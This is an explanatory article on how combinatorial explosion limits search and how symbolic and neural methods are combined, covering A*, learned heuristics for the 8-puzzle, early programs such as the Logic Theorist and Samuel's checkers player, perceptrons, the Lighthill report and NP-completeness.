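# Combining symbolic and neural problem solving, and how combinatorial explosion limits search

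## Search, symbols and neural networks

Many problems that people give to computers have a starting point, a set of permitted steps, and a goal that some sequence of steps reaches. Examples include sliding puzzles, route planning, chess and theorem proving. Artificial intelligence offers two main approaches to such problems. A symbolic method is a program that applies stated rules to explicit, readable structures, such as formulas or code. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. In a hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system, each does part of the problem solving.

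The common difficulty is combinatorial explosion, in which the number of candidate sequences grows exponentially with their length. Even a modest-looking problem can have more candidates than any computer could examine. A symbolic program applies its rules exactly but may run out of time, while a neural network can quickly pick out promising steps with no guarantee that they are right. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger draw a loose but useful contrast between symbolic AI, which they call rigorous but inflexible, and neural AI, which they call flexible but not rigorous.

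### One puzzle, two approaches

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one blank space in a 3×3 frame. Each move slides an adjacent tile into the blank space, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. The 15-puzzle and 24-puzzle are the 4×4 and 5×5 versions.

Each arrangement of the tiles is a state, and the states reachable through permitted steps make up the search space. If there are b choices at each step (the branching factor) and a solution takes d steps (the depth), there are roughly b^d sequences of that length. With 10 choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences, and a machine testing a billion of them a second would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years. Faster hardware helps little, because a machine a thousand times faster could handle problems only three steps longer in the same time.

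Lathrop's lecture slides *Heuristic search* (2019) give the 8-puzzle a branching factor of about 3 and an average solution of about 22 steps, which implies about 3.1×10^10 move sequences. Most of these revisit the same boards, since the puzzle has only about 180,000 distinct states, so a program that stores the states it has visited can easily search them all. This becomes less practical as the puzzle grows. *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2019) gives 1.0×10^13 states for the 15-puzzle, 7.7×10^24 for the 24-puzzle and 3.0×10^62 for the 7×7 version.

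A symbolic program for the puzzle stores the board as a grid of numbers, with a rule for legal steps and a test for the goal, and searches by trying steps. Its programmer can also give it a way to judge boards. The classic one is Manhattan distance, the total number of squares, horizontally and vertically, between each tile and its proper place. This total never exceeds the number of moves still required, because each move shifts one tile by one square. *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* (Felner, Korf and Hanan, 2011) explains it as the exact length of the shortest solution to an easier puzzle, in which a tile may slide onto an occupied square. Removing a rule can't make the shortest solution longer, and anyone can follow this argument and read the program.

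A neural network can instead learn to estimate how many moves remain from a given board. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, trained one for the 8-puzzle. It takes in 72 numbers that encode which tile is on which square, passes them through three intermediate layers, and outputs its estimate as a single number. The network has about 117,500 adjustable weights, and no one can tell from them why it gives a particular estimate.

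*The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes how the program generates training examples from the puzzle itself. The program scrambles the solved board with random moves and computes a target for each board it reaches. The target is 0 for a solved board; for any other, it is 1 plus the lowest current estimate among the boards one move away. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between estimate and target. All estimates count as zero at first, so every unsolved board gets the target 1. In the next round, the boards one move from the goal keep their 1 and all the others get 2. If the network learns each round well, correct distances spread outwards from the goal. The network also gives estimates for boards that were not in the training examples, and these estimates are the useful ones,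 though they may be wrong.

A network can also attempt the puzzle without a search program. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, gave seven language models (networks trained to continue text) 320 boards of size 4×4, some with blocked squares, and asked for the shortest complete list of moves in one reply, without tools. The shortest solutions ran from 10 to 40 moves. The three strongest models, Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, solved every board in all three trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 managed 56%. But only 27% of Astra's solutions were as short as possible. Astra also solved every board in a separate set needing 50 or 60 moves, but used an average of 71 more moves than necessary. The selection of boards also favored the models, because each board had a solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place, whereas many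 ordinary boards require some tiles to move away from their places first.

### Blind search, greedy search and A*

Expanding a state means generating all the states one step away from it. Search methods differ mainly in which state they expand next. Blind search has no information about which states lie closer to the goal. For instance, it may work through every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. A heuristic is a rule or function that estimates which states are worth examining first. In the puzzle, both Manhattan distance and the trained network can serve as heuristics.

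Five cities from the road map of Romania in Lathrop's slides are enough to show how the methods work. The task is to drive from Sibiu to Bucharest. The route through Fagaras is 310 km (99 + 211), and the route through Rimnicu Vilcea and Pitesti is 278 km (80 + 97 + 101). The heuristic is the straight-line distance to Bucharest, which is 253 km from Sibiu, 193 from Rimnicu Vilcea, 176 from Fagaras and 100 from Pitesti.

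Greedy best-first search always expands the state with the lowest estimate. From Sibiu it picks Fagaras, since 176 is less than 193. Fagaras leads to Bucharest, which has an estimate of 0, so the search finishes with the 310 km route. It expands very few states but misses the shorter route.

A* (pronounced "A-star") also counts the distance already travelled. For each state n it computes f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n and h is the estimated cost from n to the goal. It expands the state with the lowest f.

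| City expanded | Cities then waiting, with f = g + h |
|---|---|
| Sibiu | Rimnicu Vilcea 80 + 193 = 273; Fagaras 99 + 176 = 275 |
| Rimnicu Vilcea | Fagaras 275; Pitesti 177 + 100 = 277 |
| Fagaras | Pitesti 277; Bucharest 310 + 0 = 310 |
| Pitesti | Bucharest 278 + 0 = 278 |

A* then selects Bucharest and stops, returning the 278 km route. By the third row it has already reached Bucharest, but it does not stop there because Pitesti is still in the queue with a lower f and might lead to a shorter route.

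Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, proved that A* always finds a lowest-cost route if h never exceeds the true remaining cost and every step costs at least some fixed positive amount. Suppose A* is about to stop with a route that costs more than the best one. Then some state on the best route is still waiting, and A* has already found the lowest-cost way to it. Because h does not overestimate the remaining cost from that state, the state's f is at most the cost of the best route. That is lower than the f of the goal A* is about to select, so A* would select the waiting state instead.

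A heuristic that never overestimates is called admissible. If the estimate for Pitesti in the example were 150 rather than 100, its f would be 327, and A* would accept the 310 km route and stop before finding the shorter one through Pitesti.

With only five cities A* has no advantage over a blind search that expands cities in order of distance from Sibiu; both expand the same four before they select Bucharest. The saving comes from what lies in the wrong direction. Add Arad, 140 km from Sibiu and 366 km from Bucharest in a straight line, and the blind search expands it, since 140 is less than 278. A* gives it an f of 506 and never touches it. On the 8-puzzle there is far more to leave untouched. Lathrop's slides give these averages, over 100 random boards, for the number of states expanded:

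| Moves in the shortest solution | Blind search | A*, counting misplaced tiles | A*, Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | 13 | 12 |
| 8 | 6,384 | 39 | 25 |
| 12 | 364,404 | 227 | 73 |
| 14 | 3,473,941 | 539 | 113 |
| 24 | not given | 39,135 | 1,641 |

The work of blind search grows by a factor of about 3 per extra move between 12 and 14 moves. With the Manhattan distance heuristic, the factor is about 1.3 between 14 and 24 moves. The heuristic makes the growth much slower, but it is still exponential, so large enough puzzles remain impractical to solve. Felner and colleagues report that a memory-saving variant of A* with Manhattan distance solved random 15-puzzles optimally in under a minute, but that solving random 24-puzzles this way was impractical.

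A more accurate heuristic is therefore very valuable, which makes learning one attractive, but learned heuristics are usually not admissible. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*, observe that recent deep learning approaches often disregard admissibility. Sahay's network, trained in the ordinary way, overestimated on 34% of the 8-puzzle test boards. A* still returned a shortest solution every time, but these boards were only lightly scrambled, and the network's overestimates meant that a shortest solution was no longer guaranteed.

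### Policies and value functions

Learned guidance can take the form of a value function or a policy. A value function estimates how good a state is. In a game, this is usually the expected result. In a puzzle, it can be the number of moves remaining, in which case the value function is the same thing as a learned heuristic. A policy gives each possible next step a probability. At Sibiu, a policy might give 0.7 to the road to Rimnicu Vilcea and 0.3 to the road to Fagaras, without estimating any distances.

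A value function lets a program judge a state without following every sequence of steps from it to the end, and a policy reduces the number of choices the program considers at each step. If the policy narrows 10 choices to the best 2, the 10^20 sequences of the earlier example become 2^20, about a million, which a computer can check in well under a second. But the policy may discard the right choice. If it has a 95% chance of keeping the right choice at each step, independently of the other steps, a particular 20-step solution survives only about 36% of the time. Many programs therefore use the policy's probabilities to decide which choices to examine first, and keep the unlikely ones for later. Some combine a policy with a value function, as in Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs.

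### Four ways of combining the approaches

Hybrid systems differ in which tasks the neural and symbolic parts perform. The best known of the more detailed classifications is Henry Kautz's, which *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses to organise its survey of conference papers. But four broad arrangements cover most of the systems that matter for search.

A neural network can guide a symbolic search. The symbolic part generates the legal steps and keeps the records, and the network supplies the heuristic or the policy. According to *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026), most learned methods for finding paths in puzzles such as the Rubik's Cube work this way. One example, DeepCubeA, by Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, uses a weighted form of A* with f = λg + h, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The search is greedy when λ is 0 and plain A* when λ is 1,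 so raising λ tends to give shorter solutions but requires more search.

On the 24-puzzle, DeepCubeA generated an average of 6.4 million states per board and took 19 seconds. A symbolic solver with pattern databases, which are precomputed tables of the exact number of moves needed to solve parts of the puzzle, generated 82 billion states and took 4,240 seconds. DeepCubeA found a shortest solution on 97% of the boards. The times are not strictly comparable, because the symbolic solver guarantees a shortest solution and DeepCubeA ran its network on four graphics processors. The symbolic solver generated more than 10,000 times as many states, and that ratio does not depend on the hardware.

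A neural network can also write a symbolic program. For the 8-puzzle, a language model might write A* with Manhattan distance, and an ordinary computer could then run that code on any board without using the network again. If the code is correct, its answers carry the same guarantee as those of a correct program written by a person. But choosing a program is also a search problem. With 10 options for each of 20 instructions, there are 10^20 possible programs, so finding the right one can be as hard as solving the original problem.

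A network's output can also go to a symbolic tool or to a checker, a symbolic program that decides whether a proposed solution, program or proof is correct. Finding a 40-move solution may take an enormous search, but checking one takes only 40 applications of the rules. Cheng and Ling's evaluation used a checker to replay every plan. Of Haiku 4.5's 960 plans on the main set, 33 contained an illegal move and 389 were legal but did not end at the goal. The evaluation used the checker only for scoring, whereas a hybrid system would return each rejected plan to the network for another attempt.

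A checker verifies only the property it tests, so a legal plan that reaches the goal may still be much too long. Cheng and Ling could recognise the shortest plans because they picked boards with a known solution as long as the total tile distance, and no solution can be shorter than that distance. A network can also pass part of the problem to a tool, such as a solver, and continue from the answer. Kautz's own recent work takes this approach, and the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes the work's aim as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools.

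Finally, developers can build logic into the network's training. They take a rule that every correct answer obeys, such as "no two tiles can occupy the same square", and turn it into a penalty that grows as the network's output departs from the rule. Training then adjusts the weights towards outputs that follow the rule, and no symbolic program has to run afterwards.

Sahay did something similar with an inequality instead of a logical formula, by making overestimates count 100 times as much as underestimates in training. On the 8-puzzle, a network trained with targets shifted slightly downwards and no extra penalty avoided overestimating on 91.8% of boards. Adding the penalty raised that to 98.0%. To eliminate the remaining overestimates, Sahay had to subtract a fixed margin from every estimate after training, based on the largest excess found in a sample of 10,000 scrambled boards. Even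 then, the guarantee covers only boards like those in the sample.

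## The first problem solvers and the first neural networks reach their limits, 1950–1973

### Shannon counts the games of chess

Researchers knew how large a search could get before they had programs that could search. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories estimated the size of a full search in chess. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give 30 × 30, or roughly 10^3, possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side before someone resigns, which gives (10^3)^40, or 10^120, lines of play. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The same assumptions actually give about 3×10^106 years.

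In chess, as in the 8-puzzle, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so there are far fewer positions than sequences. Shannon estimated that there were about 10^43 possible positions, which was still too many to list in a table with the right move for each.

Shannon therefore proposed looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions reached. The score counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts the same for the opponent's pieces. Smaller terms cover weak pawns and the number of legal moves. The machine then chooses a move by a procedure called minimax. For each possible move, it finds the score White would get if Black made the reply that is worst for White, and it plays the move with the highest such score. In Shannon's example, these scores are +1, −7 and −6 for White's three moves, so White plays the first.

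Looking two moves ahead for each side requires scoring about 30^4, or 810,000, positions, and looking three moves ahead requires scoring about 730 million. The quality of play therefore depends heavily on the scoring formula, and Shannon described some of its weights as rough estimates.

### The Logic Theorist works backwards

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw designed the Logic Theorist to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The book's second chapter starts from five axioms about "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). *Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) reports that the 1956 version of the program existed only on paper, and that family members and students acted out its parts. The program first produced proofs on a computer in late 1956 and early 1957.

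The program works backward from the theorem it has to prove. It first checks whether replacing the variables in an axiom or an earlier theorem produces the goal. If that fails, it can find a new goal in two ways. To prove B, it can look for a known theorem of the form A→B and try to prove A. To prove A→C, it can look for a known theorem A→B and try to prove B→C. It treats each new goal in the same way.

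Suppose the goal is P→P. An earlier theorem in the book states that P→(P∨P), which leaves (P∨P)→P to prove. This is an axiom with P substituted for its variable, so the proof is complete. A program working forwards from the axioms would have had no basis for choosing these two steps, because infinitely many other theorems also follow. A program working backwards tries only steps that could finish a proof of the goal, though there may still be a great many.

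The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems. Shrager recently ran a version of its code published in 1963, which proved 16 of 23 theorems with a limit of 20,000 machine cycles per theorem. One of the seven failures was ¬(P∧¬P), which states that P cannot be both true and false. The run took a few seconds on a laptop, so a higher limit would have taken little extra time, but Shrager does not report trying one.

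Newell, Shaw and Simon compared their program, the Logic Theorist, with the "British Museum algorithm", which generates every one-step proof, then every two-step proof, and so on until it produces the theorem. They thought this about as sensible as setting monkeys to type out the books in the British Museum. They estimated that the algorithm would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45, ¬(P∨Q)→¬P, which the Logic Theorist proved in 12 minutes.

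The logician Hao Wang objected to this comparison in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). Wang's program used no heuristics. It proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the book's first five chapters in under three minutes of computing time, including Theorem 2.45 in less than a quarter of a second.

Wang's method keeps two lists of formulas, and asks whether the truth of everything on the left guarantees that something on the right is true. Each step removes one logical symbol. Theorem 2.45 goes as follows, with ⊢ separating the lists:

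| Step | Lists | Rule used |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬(P∨Q) ⊢ ¬P | |
| 1 | ⊢ ¬P, P∨Q | Drop a "not" on the left and move its formula to the right |
| 2 | P ⊢ P∨Q | Drop a "not" on the right and move its formula to the left |
| 3 | P ⊢ P, Q | Split an "or" on the right into its two parts |

P is now on both sides, so the theorem holds. Because every step simplifies the formulas, the procedure always stops, and it finds a counterexample if the statement is false. Some rules split the problem in two, so the work can still grow exponentially with the number of symbols, a difficulty that the theory of NP-completeness later made precise. The theorems in *Principia* are short enough that this growth doesn't matter.

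Wang expected people to object that the comparison was unfair, and he accepted that the two approaches were basically different. The programs also ran on different computers. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to model human problem solving, and they had set aside standard methods such as truth tables because these do not produce proofs in Whitehead and Russell's sense. But Wang's program did print proofs. Its results show that outperforming blind enumeration is weak evidence that a heuristic is good, because a better exact method may beat both. Wang thought partial strategies would be more interesting where no efficient general method exists, as in number theory.

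### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's methods applied only to logic. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) presented the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon developed with Shaw to separate the method of solving problems from the facts about any one problem. The user supplied the states, the permitted steps (called operators), and a table showing which operators reduce which kinds of difference.

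The program mainly used means-ends analysis, which compares the current state with the goal, picks the most important difference, and finds an operator that reduces it. If the operator can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a new goal.

The Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles that GPS solved, shows why this can work so well. Three discs of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, largest at the bottom, and the task is to move them all to the third. Only the top disc on a peg can move, and it can't go on top of a smaller one. The most important difference is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. It can't move to the third peg until the other two are on the middle peg, so getting them there becomes the goal. For that, the smallest disc must first go to the third peg, which is a legal move. Continuing in this way solves the puzzle in seven moves, the minimum, without trying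 any wrong ones.

Much of this success comes from the ranking of the differences. Placing the largest disc first works because no later step requires moving it again. Many problems have no such ranking. Suppose that in the 8-puzzle tiles 1 and 2 are in place, and the program must next put tile 3 in the top right corner, which another tile occupies. With 1 and 2 fixed, the only way to empty the corner is to slide that tile down, and then it is the only tile that can slide back in. The program has to move a correctly placed tile out of the way. A program that never undoes its progress is stuck here, and one that does needs some other way to decide which of many backward steps are worthwhile.

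Real problems are also harder because someone has to describe all the relevant states, operators and differences. This takes a few lines for a puzzle, but it could be most of the work in planning a factory's production. According to the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell focused increasingly on the inflexibilities that kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. Newell and Simon continued to support the use of explicit symbols, however, and later defended it in their physical symbol system hypothesis.

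### Samuel's checkers program learns to judge positions

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that searched ahead and scored positions much as Shannon had suggested, but gained knowledge by adjusting the weights in its own scoring formula. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes the program.

The program learned in two ways. The simpler was to store positions along with the scores its search had given them. If a later three-move search reached a position whose stored score came from another three-move search, the program had in effect looked six moves ahead while searching only three.

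The other form changed the formula. The program scored the current position directly, then scored it again by looking ahead and working back from the positions it reached. The second score is usually more accurate because it takes account of possible next moves. If the two differed, the program adjusted the weights to bring the first score closer to the second. DeepXube uses the same principle to train its 8-puzzle network, setting each board's target from the estimates one move ahead.

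Samuel had two copies of the program play each other. One changed its weights during play while the other kept its weights fixed. When the learning copy did well enough, the other took over its formula. The formula used 16 of 38 listed features of a position at a time, and the program replaced features that proved uninformative. Samuel reported that after 8 to 10 hours of play, the program could play better than he could. Shrager calls it arguably the first machine learning program, and the first to learn from self-play.

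Samuel's program combined learned judgement with symbolic search. The search supplied better scores to learn from, and the learned formula made the next search more accurate. The program was not a neural network, since every feature had a meaning that a person could understand. Its main limitation was that Samuel had written the list of features, so the program could learn how much each feature mattered but could not create new ones.

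### What a perceptron can and cannot compute

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the perceptron in 1958 as a model of how a brain might learn to recognise things. In its basic form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. It learns only when it makes a mistake. If it outputs 0 when it should output 1, it adds the inputs to their weights and lowers the threshold. If it outputs 1 when it should output 0, it does the opposite.

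If any choice of weights and threshold classifies all the training examples correctly, this rule is guaranteed to find such a choice after a finite number of corrections. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology investigated when such a choice exists.

The best-known case where none exists is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

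| First input | Second input | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No amount of training can therefore find weights that satisfy all the conditions. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

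An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and its output has a weight of −2. The total is then the sum of the two inputs, minus 2 if both are 1. This comes to 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four cases, so a threshold of ½ gives the right answers.

Rosenblatt's perceptrons already had a layer of intermediate units with fixed connections, so exclusive-or alone would have been a weak objection. Minsky and Papert's more general results covered these machines too. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points in an image is odd or even only if at least one intermediate unit takes input from every point. This task is called parity, and exclusive-or is the two-point case. They also proved that, for deciding whether a figure is all in one piece, the number of points a unit must take input from grows without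 limit as the image gets larger.

The proof for parity is short. Suppose a network computes parity and each unit takes input from at most k of the image's n points. Average the network's total over all rearrangements of the points. Rearranging doesn't change m, the number of black points, so the average must still give the right answer. This average depends only on m, and it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m runs from 0 to n, the correct answer changes n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can do this at most k times, so k must be at least n.

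Combinatorial explosion also appears here. If each intermediate unit checks whether every point in a particular group is black, computing parity requires a unit for every possible group, or 2^n − 1 units for n points. Two points require three units, which are the two inputs and the extra unit above. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had a 20×20 grid of light sensors, and its 400 points would require about 2.6×10^120 units, which is coincidentally close to Shannon's figure for chess.

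None of these results rules out networks with several layers of adjustable weights. The difficulty was training them. Rosenblatt's rule requires the correct output for each unit it trains, and the examples give this only for the final unit. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, but presented this as an intuitive judgement. Work on neural networks shrank in the 1970s, and backpropagation, a method of training several layers, did not become popular until 1986.

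### The Lighthill report

By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving a growing number of applications for artificial intelligence research. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for work on fluid flow, for an outsider's view. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his assessment, along with one long reply and three shorter comments, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

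Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered practical aims such as reading handwriting, translating languages and proving theorems. Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system, including neural networks. Category B, between them, stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". It included general problem solving, game playing and programs that handled toy blocks on a table. Lighthill found respectable if disappointing progress in A and C, but so little in B that he doubted whether artificial intelligence was a single subject.

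As a mathematician, he singled out "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion" as one general cause of the disappointments. His definition differs slightly from the usual one, b^d, which grows with the length of a solution. He was concerned with the number of ways of combining the items in a program's store of knowledge, which grows rapidly as the store gets larger. Knowledge itself therefore adds to the problem, because a program for a wider range of tasks needs more facts, and each added fact can combine with all the others.

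Theorem proving was his clearest example. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had hoped to use general procedures from mathematical logic, but combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled any gain from faster computers. He admired Terry Winograd's program for conversing in English about blocks on a table, but made a similar argument about it. A large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about this tiny world, and he expected the explosion to defeat any attempt to extend its methods to a much wider one.

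Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but argued that people deserved the credit. He described a heuristic program as one that stores a large amount of human experience with the problem. The best chess programs played at the level of an experienced club amateur, and he attributed this mainly to the human skill that had gone into their scoring formulas, with the computer contributing speed and reliability. His example of a success in category A was DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements and depended on a very careful study of the chemistry. He concluded that programs did well in narrow areas where people had supplied detailed knowledge, and that a general problem solver was as remote as ever.

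There was good evidence for much of this. GPS needed a person to supply its table of differences, and even Samuel's program needed a list of features. But Lighthill overstated the point when he wrote that a heuristic search requires stored human estimates of how close each state is to the goal. Manhattan distance is a short formula that follows from the rules of the puzzle and applies to every board. Samuel's program had also found its own weights, some of them better than Samuel could have chosen. Lighthill did not discuss that program, and remarked only that people did not consider learning programs applicable to computer chess at the time.

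### The replies, and the effect on British research

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the long reply. He redefined category B as basic research into the principles of intelligent behaviour, and considered combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against it. He wrote that researchers had developed heuristics because they had known for years that they could not search every path. He argued that a heuristic was no less scientifically interesting if a person had supplied it, and that no one could yet tell how far heuristics would go with large stores of knowledge. But he admitted that no solution was in sight for making a program create its own heuristics.

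Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly sided with Lighthill, pointed out that heuristics had at least one general principle, the theorem of Hart, Nilsson and Raphael on A*. He did not expect many more. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh research group, complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers.

One of those Americans was John McCarthy of Stanford University, who had given artificial intelligence its name. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he argued that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of the structure of information and of problem solving, whether in people, animals or machines. On this view, the need to put detailed knowledge into programs was no embarrassment. How to represent that knowledge was a hard research question, and most researchers thought they would have to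 make progress on it before programs could acquire knowledge on their own.

McCarthy also disputed Lighthill's account of chess. Early programmers had assumed, as Lighthill did, that the scoring formula mattered most, but experiments showed that choosing which moves to examine mattered more. When a program made a mistake, it had usually failed to examine a line of play rather than misjudged the position at the end of one. For this reason, some newer programs used simpler scoring formulas than older ones.

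McCarthy replied that the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning", and that a heuristic usually meant a device for reducing it. Shannon had indeed calculated its size for chess in 1950, and Newell, Shaw and Simon had used it to argue for the Logic Theorist. But Lighthill's complaint was about the explosion's implications, and McCarthy conceded that some people had been too optimistic, if only briefly, about general heuristics for theorem proving. He also conceded that the inventors of GPS and of PLANNER, a later programming language for problem solving, had published predictions based on the mistaken belief that any knowledge could fit their schemes. He rated the field's progress as only moderately successful, and criticised researchers for announcing that a program had done something new without explaining how.

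The report seems to have had a large effect in Britain. According to a later introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues, it caused a massive loss of confidence in artificial intelligence among British academics and at the funding council, which lasted almost a decade. The introduction gives no figures for the money lost, and British research had other weaknesses. Sutherland, who was defending the field, thought much of the country's basic work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He advised against spending a sum such as £1 million on it at once because there were too few first-class researchers. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major British programme came only in September 1982, with a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" whose findings became part of the government-backed Alvey Programme.

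## What was proved about combinatorial explosion, 1971–2008

Lighthill blamed combinatorial explosion for much of the field's disappointment. But a problem is not necessarily hard just because one method takes exponential time to solve it. Another method may be far faster, as Wang's program was on the theorems of *Principia*. Proving that a problem is hard requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Stephen Cook of the University of Toronto took a first step towards such a proof in 1971, two years before the Lighthill report.

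### Satisfiability and NP-completeness

Cook started with logical formulas whose variables are either true or false. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of values makes a formula true. For example, (A∨B) ∧ (¬A∨C) ∧ (¬B∨¬C), where ∧ means "and", is true when A and C are true and B is false, because those values satisfy all three bracketed parts, called clauses. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100, or about 1.3×10^30, possible assignments, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula.

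Theorists usually count a method as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such a method. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can verify a "yes" answer in polynomial time when given a solution. In *P Versus NP*, Richard Karp gives Sudoku as an example of a puzzle that seems hard to solve but whose solution is easy to check. SAT is also in NP.

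Cook (1971), in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, proved that a polynomial-time method for SAT would provide one for every problem in NP. The proof takes a program that checks proposed solutions to the problem and turns its run into a formula. The program runs on a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and it finishes within T steps. The formula has a variable for each statement "square s holds symbol x at step t", and others for the machine's internal state and its position on the tape. Its clauses require the tape to start with the given problem, each step to follow from the previous one by the machine's rules, and the run to end in acceptance. The clauses leave the proposed solution open, so any assignment that satisfies the formula describes a solution together with a successful check of it. With 10 symbols and 1,000 steps, the tape alone requires 10 million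 variables, but this number grows only with the square of T.

A problem in NP to which all the others reduce in this way is NP-complete. Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, credits the concept to Cook and, independently, to Leonid Levin. Karp (1972), in *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems*, used Cook's theorem to show that 21 problems in areas such as routing, packing and scheduling are NP-complete. If any one of these problems has a polynomial-time method, they all do. SAT remains NP-complete if every clause has at most three parts, but Cook pointed out that it has a polynomial-time method if every clause has at most two.

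None of this proves that SAT is hard. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but Karp calls this the most central open question in theoretical computer science. Cook said that his paper established no minimum running time. He had not even found formulas that force the Davis–Putnam procedure, a method for SAT from 1960, to take more than polynomial time. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not prove that SAT takes exponential time, since some growth rates, such as n^(log n), lie between polynomial and exponential.

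### Planning may be harder still

Planning programs often use a language called STRIPS, in which a state is a list of conditions that are true or false. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before the program can apply it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and researchers generally assume that its hardest problems, the PSPACE-complete ones, are harder than any in NP, though no one has proved even that P and PSPACE differ.

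Planning may not be in NP, partly because the shortest plan can be exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, or about 1.8×10^19 for 64 discs. Writing out a plan that long would take centuries, so a procedure for checking it would be of little use.

A program can still decide whether a plan exists without storing one. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, it tries every state as the halfway point and checks each half the same way, with a limit of N/2 steps. It checks the second half in the memory it used for the first. With n conditions there are at most 2^n states, so a plan that never repeats a state has fewer than 2^n steps. The program needs to halve this number only n times, so it holds roughly n states in memory at once, although it may take astronomically long.

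Bylander's result holds even if no operator has more than two preconditions and two postconditions. If operators can make conditions true but never false, no plan needs more steps than there are conditions, and the problem drops to NP-complete. Bylander also found a few cases that can be solved in polynomial time. One covers a slightly modified blocks world, in which a program can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Means-ends analysis, the method of the General Problem Solver, appeared to be enough in only one of the polynomial cases, where the operators had no preconditions. Bylander called the results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", meaning planning by programs that work on any problem described to them.

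### Proofs that no guidance can shorten

The pigeonhole principle is the obvious fact that n pigeons cannot each have their own box if there are only n − 1 boxes. Haken (1985) showed in *The intractability of resolution* that resolution, a widely used proof method, needs exponentially many steps to prove this. Unlike the results about NP and PSPACE, this theorem does not depend on an unproved assumption.

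Resolution has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from the clauses "A or x" and "B or not x". To prove that a formula has no solution, a program applies the rule until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. For example, x together with "not x or y" gives y, and y together with "not y" gives the empty clause. In the pigeonhole formula, each variable represents whether a particular pigeon is in a particular box. The clauses require every pigeon to have a box and forbid any two pigeons to share one.

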